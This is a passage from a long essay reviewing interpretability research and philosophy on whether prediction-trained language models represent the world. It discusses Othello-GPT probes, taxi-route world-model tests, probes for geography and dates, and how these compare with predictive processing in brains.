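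Li and colleagues also measured how much each prediction depended on the encoded state of each tile. In the model trained on random games, a prediction depended almost entirely on the tiles that made the move legal. In the championship model, it depended on many other tiles as well, presumably because expert players consider the whole position. The two models seem to have learned to use the encoded board differently because they were trained to predict different moves.

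### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT, so Li and colleagues concluded that its encoding of the board was not linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The model trained on random games primarily encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which Nanda and colleagues call "mine" and "yours", rather than whether the disc is black or white.

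A linear probe can't recover a disc's colour from this encoding because the colour depends on a product of two values. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add weighted copies of m and t but can't multiply them. A probe with two layers can approximate the product, so it can recover the colour.

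Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify tiles as mine, yours or empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black, white or empty. The researchers could also intervene more simply, changing a tile from "yours" to "mine" by adding one vector to the activation at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. They could also "erase" a disc by adding the vector for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

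This result bears on how to identify what a state represents. "Black" and "mine" apply to the same discs on black's turns and to opposite discs on white's, so the researchers could tell which one the model represented. It represented "mine", although people had first looked for "black". This makes sense for the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are described as one's own or the opponent's.

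Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also encode which discs have just changed colour. When they subtracted the vector for "flipped" for a tile whose disc had just flipped, the model's predictions moved towards those for a board without that flip. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this was less effective than changing the encoded board directly.

Other researchers have repeated and extended the work:

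- Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student research report, recreated the linear probes and altered the encoded board with almost perfect results.
- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.
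- *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) broke down an Othello model's activations into simpler features. It found patterns on the board in the early layers, while deeper layers kept track of how the moves changed it.

Seven designs gave similar results, so the encoded board was unlikely to be a quirk of one network. These results provide less evidence about how the networks compute the board.

### Many local rules

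*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on research from summer 2024, found evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board position by combining many rules, each of which concerns a small part of the board and is usually but not always right. A person would normally start with the first four discs and update the board after each move.

For example, when someone has played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 holds one of the current player's discs. The model then takes more layers to reach the correct board, because other rules have to outweigh the mistake. The probabilities that probes assign to a tile often rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if many rules were shifting the encoding in different directions.

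The model's choice of moves also involves many local detectors. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the far end. In three of the later layers, the researchers found individual neurons that each respond to a small group of these patterns. Together, these neurons detect about three-quarters of the patterns with very high accuracy. Other neurons respond to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal late in the game.

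Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model doesn't always compute the whole board before predicting a move. From about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct state of all 64 tiles. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work well. Yet altering the encoded board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The model seems to use the board alongside other methods.

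These findings count against the model having learned one short procedure for playing Othello, but they don't show that it has no representation of the board. Most of the local rules are for working out what is on each tile, and the interventions show that later processing depends on the result. Similarly, a person who estimates the time from the light, the traffic and their hunger is still estimating the time.

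It is also unclear whether such a network could do better than local rules. Commenters on the report pointed out that updating the board one move at a time can take up to 60 steps, while the model has only eight layers. A transformer can't feed its finished board for one move back into the early layers when it processes the next. Another commenter compared the local rules to an ordinary program for checking legal moves, which also runs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, an observer might not recognise the program's simple logic. The report does not rule out that the model has a succinct algorithm as well as the local rules.

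The local rules could also help researchers test for misrepresentation. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues mostly changed correct encodings of the board into incorrect ones and showed that the predictions changed with them. Harding's test instead starts with a mistake the model makes by itself. In the rare cases where Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, researchers could check whether the encoded board is wrong and whether correcting it makes the model predict a legal move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests studying these errors, which may come from unusual positions that the rules handle badly.

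### A map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests for a world model are too easy. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as games and street maps. They prove that a model has recovered the rules if, after every possible sequence, it allows exactly the next tokens that are legal. But a model can predict legal tokens almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the rules.

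Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column a probability of one-seventh will suggest only legal moves on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full. The model does this without tracking how many discs are in each column. The error would appear only over long sequences, when the model allowed a move in a column that earlier moves had filled.

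Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations instead of single tokens. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. On a street grid, going one block north and then one block east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. If the model allows a route from that corner after one sequence but not the other, it has failed to treat the two endpoints as the same place. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuations may be possible from only one of those states, and the model should allow them only after the sequence that leads there. The mathematics of prediction gave a similar reason to look beyond the next token, since two pasts can lead to the same prediction for that token but different predictions for later ones.

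To apply these tests, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of recorded taxi rides in Manhattan, generated turn-by-turn directions between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. Some training routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and some were random walks.

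The models did well on the usual tests. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by each model's predictions, it looked little like Manhattan. It contained flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

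The tests of continuations are strict, because a few false turns can make a reconstructed map look very strange. The failure with detours is harder to dismiss, because a driver with a good map can find a new route after a forced wrong turn, while one who has only learned familiar routes may get lost. The taxi models were closer to the second driver, although they could handle far more routes than they had memorised.

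The models may still have had internal states that represented location. A person can know which corner they are on and be wrong about how the streets connect. A probe for the taxi's location tests the first kind of knowledge, and Vafa and colleagues' measures test the second. A claim that a model has a "world model" in the sense of a coherent map requires evidence of both.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to two Othello models. The model trained on random games did well, while the model trained on championship games did badly, even though it usually predicted legal moves. This fits the difference in their training data, since random games include strange positions that test the rules thoroughly, while the championship games were far fewer and covered a much smaller range of positions. The incoherence of some models is therefore not evidence that every model trained on prediction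 is incoherent. However, the coherence of the model trained on random games depended on a supply of such games, which has no counterpart in ordinary text.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar gap between prediction and understanding for planetary orbits. A model predicted the orbits well, but the force law they derived from it was wrong. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately long before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. If a model can predict a planet's next position from a regularity in the orbits, training does little to make it learn the force that produces them. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves depend directly on the discs, so it is hard to predict them well in every position without keeping track of the board.

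### A world that consists of moves

Othello-GPT is a good test of what prediction alone can produce because it had no post-training, no human ratings and no text describing the rules. It came to encode the board, which was absent from its input, and used that encoding to predict moves. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model trained only to predict the next token can encode nothing except which tokens tend to follow which.

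The model's internal board also meets the main conditions in the theories of content. It carries information about the state of the game, and training plausibly kept it because this information improved the predictions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest for games. Millière and Buckner consider Othello-GPT a paradigm case of a world model in a minimal sense, meaning an internal structure that mirrors the model's environment and that the model relies on to succeed. They add that there is no evidence that the model uses the board to try out sequences of future moves, which would meet a stricter standard. The version trained on random games was under no pressure to learn this, because its training never rewarded winning.

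The evidence that the encoding mirrors the board's layout is weaker than the evidence that it records what is on each tile. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights for all the tiles and found a shape that partly resembled the grid, but probes on a network with random weights also produced a jumbled version of the grid. This weakness matters for theories that base content on structural correspondence, but not for a theory that requires only information and a function, because a separate state for each tile would satisfy it.

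Generalizing from Othello to the rest of the world is harder, because a game is unusual in that its moves and rules fully determine its position. Two people can play a real game of Othello by calling out moves, without a board or discs. By contrast, saying "turn left" doesn't create a street, and no amount of writing about Paris determines where its bridges are.

This closeness removes some of the difficulties that make content about the world controversial. A program generated the 20 million random games without any physical discs, so if the model's states have content, it concerns an abstract game. Suppose the same moves had controlled a panel of lights that turned red or green by the rules of Othello. The transcripts would be identical, and the trained model could be too. We could say that the model represented the game in both cases, because anything that follows those rules is a game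 of Othello. That reply doesn't work for coins and factory machines, or for two cities with the same street plan, because they are different things even if they share a structure.

The random games also contained only legal moves, so the true state of the board was always a good guide to what could come next, whereas a sentence about Poland's capital can be out of date or mistaken. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would keep track of the truth when most of its text was wrong. Researchers could test this by training a model on transcripts in which players share a false belief about the position, while other tokens describe the actual board. If the model encoded both the believed and actual boards, intervening on each could show which predictions depended on it.

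## Experiments inside models trained on ordinary text

Researchers knew every fact about the Othello games their models learned from, but nobody can list all the facts underlying a corpus of web pages. To look for representations of the world in ordinary language models, researchers have therefore mostly chosen subjects where the facts have already been measured, such as colours, the coordinates of cities and the dates when people died. The results are still hard to interpret, because patterns in people's words partly reflect the world, so a model that had learned only those patterns would partly reflect it too.

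### Colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how language models represent colour words with how people see colours. They used a chart of 330 colour chips, each named by 51 people. Every chip has a position in a three-dimensional space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The researchers ran sentences containing colour words, such as "the skirt is red", through the models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA and recorded the activations.

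BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and ELECTRA learned to spot replaced words. All three learned from text without pictures, but none learned by predicting the next token. The results are therefore more direct evidence about what a model can learn from text than about what it can learn from next-token prediction.

For the 18 most common colour words, the researchers compared the similarities between activations with the similarities between colours. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two always rank pairs of colours in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. In the sentences designed for the study, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, so the two rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict a colour chip's position in the CIELAB colour space from the activations for its names.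 They scored the map by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the colours. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78.

But simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur around it, scored 0.23 on the first test and 0.72 on the second. Statistics on which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17 and 0.71. Abdou and colleagues concluded that large models capture the structure of colour markedly better than simple ones. Even so, statistics on which words occur together captured most of the correspondence.

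### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They used Llama-2 and Pythia base models, which had been trained only to predict text. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They also collected places in the United States and New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, took the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the place's coordinates or the relevant date from that activation.

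In the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died. The score for places within New York City was only 0.36, presumably because few texts mention most of its schools and bus stops. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Probes that could do more computation of their own barely improved on linear ones, so the information was in a simple form.

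A probe can score well even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, active when a place is in that country. During training, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and attach it to that country's feature. It would then predict latitudes well, but the latitudes would come from the probe, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

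Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.07 when the probe had been trained on other places in the country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers considered this weak evidence for a map, since the model might still have features for larger regions as well as countries.

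### What word statistics can explain

Texts about places in the same region tend to share words for its languages, foods and weather. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far such associations could explain Gurnee and Tegmark's results. He applied the same kind of probe to the same names, but replaced the models' activations with fixed word vectors. For a name with several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia links, where each place or person has a single vector of its own, even when two share a name, like Paris in France and Paris in Texas.

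The table shows the results for places and people that have such a Wikipedia vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One vector per Wikipedia entry | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
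| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The language models' advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Always guessing the average coordinates of the places in a country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude, better than any of the models. Llama-2 had some information about where places are within a country, while GloVe's averaged word vectors had almost none. Across all the places with a GloVe vector, the within-country correlation between predicted and actual latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average location of that continent's places.

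Many of the words that track location have no obvious connection to it. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for the names of American universities. These associations help a probe find longitude, though they contain nothing like a map.

Barenholtz shows that one can't tell from a probe's success whether a model represents location or holds a rich record of word associations. He does not conclude that language models have no internal model of the world. The Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because someone had already established which Paris each one was for, whereas a language model has to work this out from the name.

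Other researchers have worked out why such a record should have the shape of the thing described. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a score for how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

score(i, j) = ln [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. If two words occur together 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, the score is 0.41. Systems such as Word2Vec learn vectors that approximately encode these scores.

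Suppose that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls as they get further apart. Then the two directions in which the months' vectors vary most give month number t the coordinates

(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12)),

up to a constant factor. These are 12 equally spaced points around a circle, in calendar order. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, since the last year doesn't lead back to the first, and a rough map for American states. The researchers found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, such as those among musical chords, where it explains why vectors learned for chords form the circle of fifths.

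Karkada and colleagues then deleted every case in which one month occurred near another from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the reverse, and a handful of such seasonal words was enough to reconstruct the calendar, though number words, which have no season, were not enough.

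This explanation relies entirely on word statistics, but those statistics are shaped by the fact that the year has seasons. A circle of months that comes from word statistics could therefore still be related to the calendar, just as a number calculated from the coin tosses tracked which coin was in use. It remains open whether the model succeeds because the circle matches the calendar or only because it matches the way people use the names of months.

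### Moving cities and dates

Researchers have also changed activations to test what information models use. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in a Llama-2 model whose activity correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a famous work and ended with "was written in 19", and found that fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. They tested only three works this way, but the result shows that the base model uses something correlated with dates.

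In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave the model prompts that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". For each prompt, they shifted the activation for the city so that the probe's reading moved either towards the true coordinates or away from them.

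Moving the reading away from the truth reduced the model's accuracy by 0.4959, to almost zero, so the model must originally have named the wrong country about half the time. Moving the reading towards the truth increased accuracy by only 0.0018. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. But if it worked out countries from coordinates, correcting the coordinates should have fixed more of its mistakes.

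The large loss is also hard to interpret. An activation can move away from the correct coordinates indefinitely, and after 80 steps it may be so unlike what the later layers normally receive that the model fails whether or not it had been using coordinates. For a different task, the researchers compared their changes with random ones and found that the random changes did not affect accuracy, but they report no such comparison for next-word prediction.

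That other task gave more specific evidence. The researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then shifted an earlier activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as one would expect if later layers used the location. However, the scores didn't change enough for the classifier to choose another country, and its answers were not the model's own predictions. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing one disc usually gave almost exactly the predictions that the altered board required.

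### Capitals and capital letters

Williams's example of Poland and Warsaw drew on an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, a small base model, and converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. The top prediction was at first "Poland", then switched abruptly to "Warsaw" about two-thirds of the way through the network, when one layer added a particular vector to the activation.

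To find out what this vector did, the researchers inserted it into the last few layers while the model was processing nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". This text contains no cue for a capital, and the model would normally continue with "China". Across 248 countries and territories, adding the vector raised the correct capital from about tenth place in the model's ranking to about third, and made it the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in 37% of cases. The researchers think many of these involve countries that appear in text too rarely for the model to have learned a strong link with the capital. The model sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

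Something similar happens in ordinary sentences. In an experiment from the 2023 paper *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the model GPT-J continued "A couple of years ago I visited Italy, and" by describing Florence. When researchers added a vector for the country–capital task, it described the Colosseum and the Roman Forum instead.

These results show that some models use a general operation to get from a country to its capital, as well as separate facts about each country. It is less clear from them whether the operation concerns cities or the names of cities. Merullo and colleagues found that the same kind of operation capitalizes a word or puts a verb into the past tense. It was more reliable on those tasks, having no real effect in only 4% of cases for capital letters and 19% for verbs. Turning "walk" into "walked" is an operation on words, and nothing about the mechanism indicates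 that going from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is a different kind of operation.

### Sydney or Canberra

The experiment that Williams suggested could separate the two possibilities. It requires cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, as with Canberra and Sydney. Suppose that a layer in a base model arranges countries and cities so that later layers can get from one to the other. Researchers could adjust this arrangement in two ways:

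- Towards the facts, so that Canberra is related to Australia as Warsaw is to Poland.
- Towards the word statistics, so that Sydney is related to Australia in that way.

Researchers would make similar adjustments for other countries, then measure which change improved the model's predictions more across many relevant texts. If the change towards the facts helped more, this would be evidence that the model relies on the match between its activations and actual capitals. Researchers could also weaken each match and see which change harmed predictions more.

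The measure of improvement has to fit the model's task. Williams takes a base model's task to be producing probable text, so the right measure is the probability it gives to the words that people wrote. Chen and colleagues' experiment falls short because it scored a base model against the true countries instead. It also lacked a rival structure for comparison, because it altered only the match with real locations.

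The result would also depend on which word statistics the researchers chose as the rival explanation. Hardly anyone follows "the capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", so a model that had only learned the usual continuation of that phrase would favor Canberra. Researchers who tested only against simple co-occurrence would then wrongly conclude that the model tracked the fact. A more demanding test would include the statistics of such phrases as a rival. It would also use subjects where most people state a fact wrongly but the truth can be inferred from their other remarks, as in the case where Poland has moved its capital but few writers have heard.

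Chen and colleagues' tiny improvement also suggests a practical problem. If a trained model's activations already suit its later layers, almost any change to them will make the model worse. Researchers may therefore learn more by weakening the two matches equally than by strengthening them, provided they also measure the damage done by random changes of the same size.

### Tracing the steps in larger models

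More recent research has followed the steps that much larger models take to reach an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed chatbot. They used circuit tracing, a method that replaces parts of the network with an approximation made of more interpretable units, called features, and traces which features affect which.

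In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, but the prompt doesn't mention Texas. They found that features for Texas became active as the model produced its answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore taken an intermediate step that wasn't in the prompt, and the result was as specific as in the Othello experiment.

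This is hard to explain if the model only associates "Dallas" with "Austin". The features are plausibly about Texas itself, but they might still track a cluster of associated words. Lindsey and colleagues also found that some of the same features were active when they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These features are unlikely to be about the words of any one language, though they could still be about a pattern of use that the languages share.

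Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so these results don't show what prediction alone can produce. Much of the mechanism may have formed during pretraining, but establishing that would require comparing the model before and after post-training.

The same holds for Anthropic's study of line breaks, which used the same model. Karkada and colleagues cite it as a case of a model relying on the shape of its representations, which is more than most probe results establish. But these representations form curves that track a character count, so their content is linguistic in the broad sense. The curves' purpose is in little doubt, partly because the character count is in the input and the model needs it for its prediction.

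In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues study representations that a model can put into words. The title refers to a theory of the mind in which a shared workspace makes information available to many processes at once. How widely information is available inside a model is a separate question from what it is about, since a model could use information about a word's spelling in many ways and information about a city in only one.

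A language model may also represent where things are in one problem without having a general map that it uses for all of them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on spatial reasoning. Probes recovered the relevant spatial information from the middle layers with an R² of at most about 0.40. In the post-trained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the activations shifted the answers towards those for a different route. But the information was short-lived, and the models did not use one consistent representation across tasks.

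### Do text and images lead to the same representations?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that the representations in models trained on text resemble those in models trained on images, and that the resemblance grows as models improve. Their explanation is that texts and images are both products of the same world, and that better models come closer to its underlying structure. One might not expect this resemblance if a text model's representations came only from the peculiarities of text.

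Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at prediction, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They said it was unclear whether this meant strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. This kind of local similarity partly survived Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance.

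*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests whether word statistics explain the agreement. It compares the distances between representations in each of two language models with those in a vision model trained without language. The rank agreement was 0.39, and 84% of the association remained after the researchers controlled for how often words occur together in text. This is evidence against the idea that co-occurrence alone explains the agreement. But language models also learn patterns that involve many words and their order, and controlling for co-occurrence may not remove much of that information.

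The same paper gives a reason not to rely too much on distances between activations. Researchers can stretch a model's activation space in some directions and adjust the rest of the network to compensate, so that every prediction stays the same. The stretching still changes the distances between activations, so it can create or remove a match with the distances in another model.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers on the colour study, has used such similarities to answer the octopus argument. In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), he argues that a system can probably learn from text alone what words refer to. People everywhere talk about much the same world, so the relations among concepts are similar across languages, and between text and images. If the relations among words are similar enough to those among images, someone could match "coconut" with pictures of coconuts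 by finding where the word fits among other words and where the pictures fit among other pictures, without being told that they go together.

Whether this works depends on how irregular the structures are. The distances between months don't show which point on the circle is January, because the circle looks the same when it is turned by any number of months or flipped over. There are therefore 24 ways to match it with the calendar. Links to words such as "snow" reduce the number, but snow falls in July in parts of the southern hemisphere. Søgaard's argument relies on the whole vocabulary, which has far more irregularities than the 12 months do, so there may be only one good match. Finding only one would be an empirical discovery about language, and it would show that text contains much more information about reference than Bender and Koller supposed.

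A match between the octopus's states and pictures would not by itself show that those states refer to coconuts. Finding the match requires access to both, and the octopus has only the telegraph signals. It doesn't use pictures to predict the next message, so the match with pictures can't explain why its predictions succeed. The match with actual coconuts might explain this, if the octopus predicts what the islanders will say about a coconut by keeping track of what they can do with one.

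## Comparison with brains and with people who lack a sense

A brain has no direct contact with coconuts either. It receives electrical signals from the eyes, ears and skin, and according to one influential theory, it learns about the world by predicting those signals.

### The brain as a predictor

The theory is called predictive processing, and its best-known advocates are the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. They think the brain contains a generative model, which *A tale of two densities* defines as a statistical model of how sensory observations arise. The brain uses the model to predict its next input and compares the prediction with what arrives. *Narrative as active inference* explains that this saves effort because the brain only has to process the difference, called the prediction error. The brain then uses the error to improve the model.

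Suppose someone expects a cup to be 30 cm away, and a glance suggests 36 cm, so the prediction error is 6 cm. How far they should revise their estimate depends on how reliable the expectation and the glance are. If v is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the expectation and w is the variance of the glance, and both uncertainties follow a bell curve, then Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = expectation + [v/(v + w)] × prediction error

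If v is 4 and w is 2, the new estimate is 34 cm. In poor light w might be 12, and the estimate would move only to 31.5 cm.

A brain can also reduce prediction error by acting, for instance by moving the hand until it feels the cup where the brain expected it. Friston's version of the theory, active inference, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same error.

There is good evidence that some brain circuits make predictions. When an animal moves, its brain sends its sensory areas a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of the sensations the movement should cause, and this weakens the response to those sensations. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) say in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that many animals, including relatively simple ones, have such circuits. Brains also tend to respond more strongly to unexpected sounds and images,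 but this is weaker evidence of prediction, because neurons may simply respond less to anything repeated.

It is much less certain that the whole brain works this way. Critics have asked why an animal that minimises prediction error doesn't stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so the room would soon violate their expectations. That may be right, but if theorists can choose what an animal expects, they can describe almost any behaviour as reducing error.

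The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski argues that generative models, if brains have them, are representations in the same sense as maps. A map shares its structure with a place, guides a traveller's actions, can be consulted from elsewhere, and can be wrong. A generative model also shares its structure with the causes of sensory input and guides action. The brain can run it without current input, as in imagination, and prediction errors let the animal detect its own mistakes. Othello-GPT's internal board matches the state of the game and guides the model's predictions, but it is harder to say how a base model could detect that it was wrong about the world, because its training error measures only how well it predicted the text.

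### The parity argument

Defenders of language models can use predictive processing to argue for treating brains and machines alike:

1. Brains learn largely by predicting their input.
2. Some brain states are about the world.
3. So learning by prediction doesn't prevent a system from having states about the world.
4. So the fact that a machine learned by prediction doesn't show that it lacks such states.

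Scott Alexander defends this comparison in his Astral Codex Ten post, along with his argument about levels of optimisation. He suggests that children learn to add partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) go further in *Predictive Minds*, describing language models as unusual active inference systems. They argue that a model that learns to predict language must implicitly model the world, because language reflects the world.

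The parity argument has a weaker conclusion. It removes one reason for denying that language models represent the world, but gives no reason to think that they do. It therefore needs less support. Even if predictive processing is false as a theory of the whole brain, step 3 holds if a single brain state came to be about the world through prediction.

Alexander also compares the curves that Claude uses to count characters with the brain's grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires at many places, in a repeating pattern across the floor, and the cells' combined activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. He presents both codes as the sort of structure that a system develops by learning to predict. But Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigation, which suggests that the system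 is largely preconfigured and that experience then calibrates it. If so, the torus comes more from evolution than from prediction during the animal's life. A language model usually starts training with random weights, so more of its structure has to come from learning to predict.

### Acting, staying alive and sensing

Predicting words may also differ from predicting sensations in ways that affect what a system represents. Pezzulo and colleagues think that animals acquire models of the world by acting in it, while AI systems learn mostly from data that someone else has selected. They think a world model must also capture how the agent's actions change the environment. A child handles cups and sees some break before learning the word "fragile", so the word describes something the child already knows. Robot developers often work in the reverse order, starting with a language model and then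 adding vision and movement.

Acting lets a learner test what causes what. A child who pushes a cup off a table finds out that pushing makes it fall, whereas someone who has only seen cups fall may not know what made them fall. A text-only model can't run such tests while it trains, but its training text describes many that people have run. Astronomers can't move stars either, yet their beliefs are still about stars. Being unable to intervene limits what a learner can find out, but it doesn't show that the learner's states are about nothing.

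Kulveit and colleagues think that the difference between language models and animals is one of degree. A model's outputs already affect the world when people publish them or follow its advice. The models of 2023 lacked a fast way to learn from these effects, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year. To show why feedback helps, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras. The person could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens is them. Developers now provide some of this feedback by training coding agents on the results of running their own code. The objection from action therefore applies to base models but not to every AI system.

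Animals also have bodies to keep alive. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how the brain predicts the body's future needs and prepares for them, as when an animal looks for shelter before it gets cold. Things can therefore go well or badly for the animal by its own standards. *The Problem of Meaning* says that the information a computer processes means something only to its users. It proposes that an artificial agent could have a standard of its own if it worked to minimise "expected free energy". In Friston's theory, this quantity combines how far the agent expects to be from its preferred states with how uncertain it expects to remain. The paper also considers the objection that a program without a material body would only simulate an agent with its own standards.

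Things matter to an animal because it needs to survive. On teleosemantic theories, though, selection through training can give a network's states content even if nothing matters to the network. Someone who thinks that states have content only if things matter to the system therefore has to explain why selection isn't enough.

Brains also receive sensory signals caused directly by the world, while language models receive text that people produced. Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model to someone who can only overhear conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If this listener heard that a woman drew her sword and cried "Heretics must die!", the scene could be from medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game. The listener would have to keep all these possibilities open, and the imaginary worlds would seem as real as the actual one.

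This is a more serious difficulty for a base model than its lack of a body. Someone who wrongly predicts that a tiger will stay still can see the mistake when it moves. A base model can't rely on text to correct a mistake that most writers share, as the example of Warsaw showed. This is still a difference of degree, because illusions can mislead everyone in the same way. But a person can check an illusion by walking around it or touching it, while a text-only model can check a text only against other texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who defend grounding without a body, also call models' complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case.

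Pezzulo and colleagues give evidence that animals learn differently from language models, and that the animals' way of learning works. They do not claim to have found a limit on passive learning. They say nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some subjects, such as space.

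### Minds without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the parity argument's second premise, at least for the simpler activities of brains. As radical enactivists, they hold that basic minds consist in skilled interaction with the world and don't represent it. In their view, a person catching a ball responds to it without any internal state that represents where it is. They argue that a state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate, and that a brain state doesn't gain such conditions by correlating with the world. They accept that evolution explains why a frog's response is directed at flies, but deny that it gives the frog a state that represents its target as, say, a fly rather than a small dark thing.

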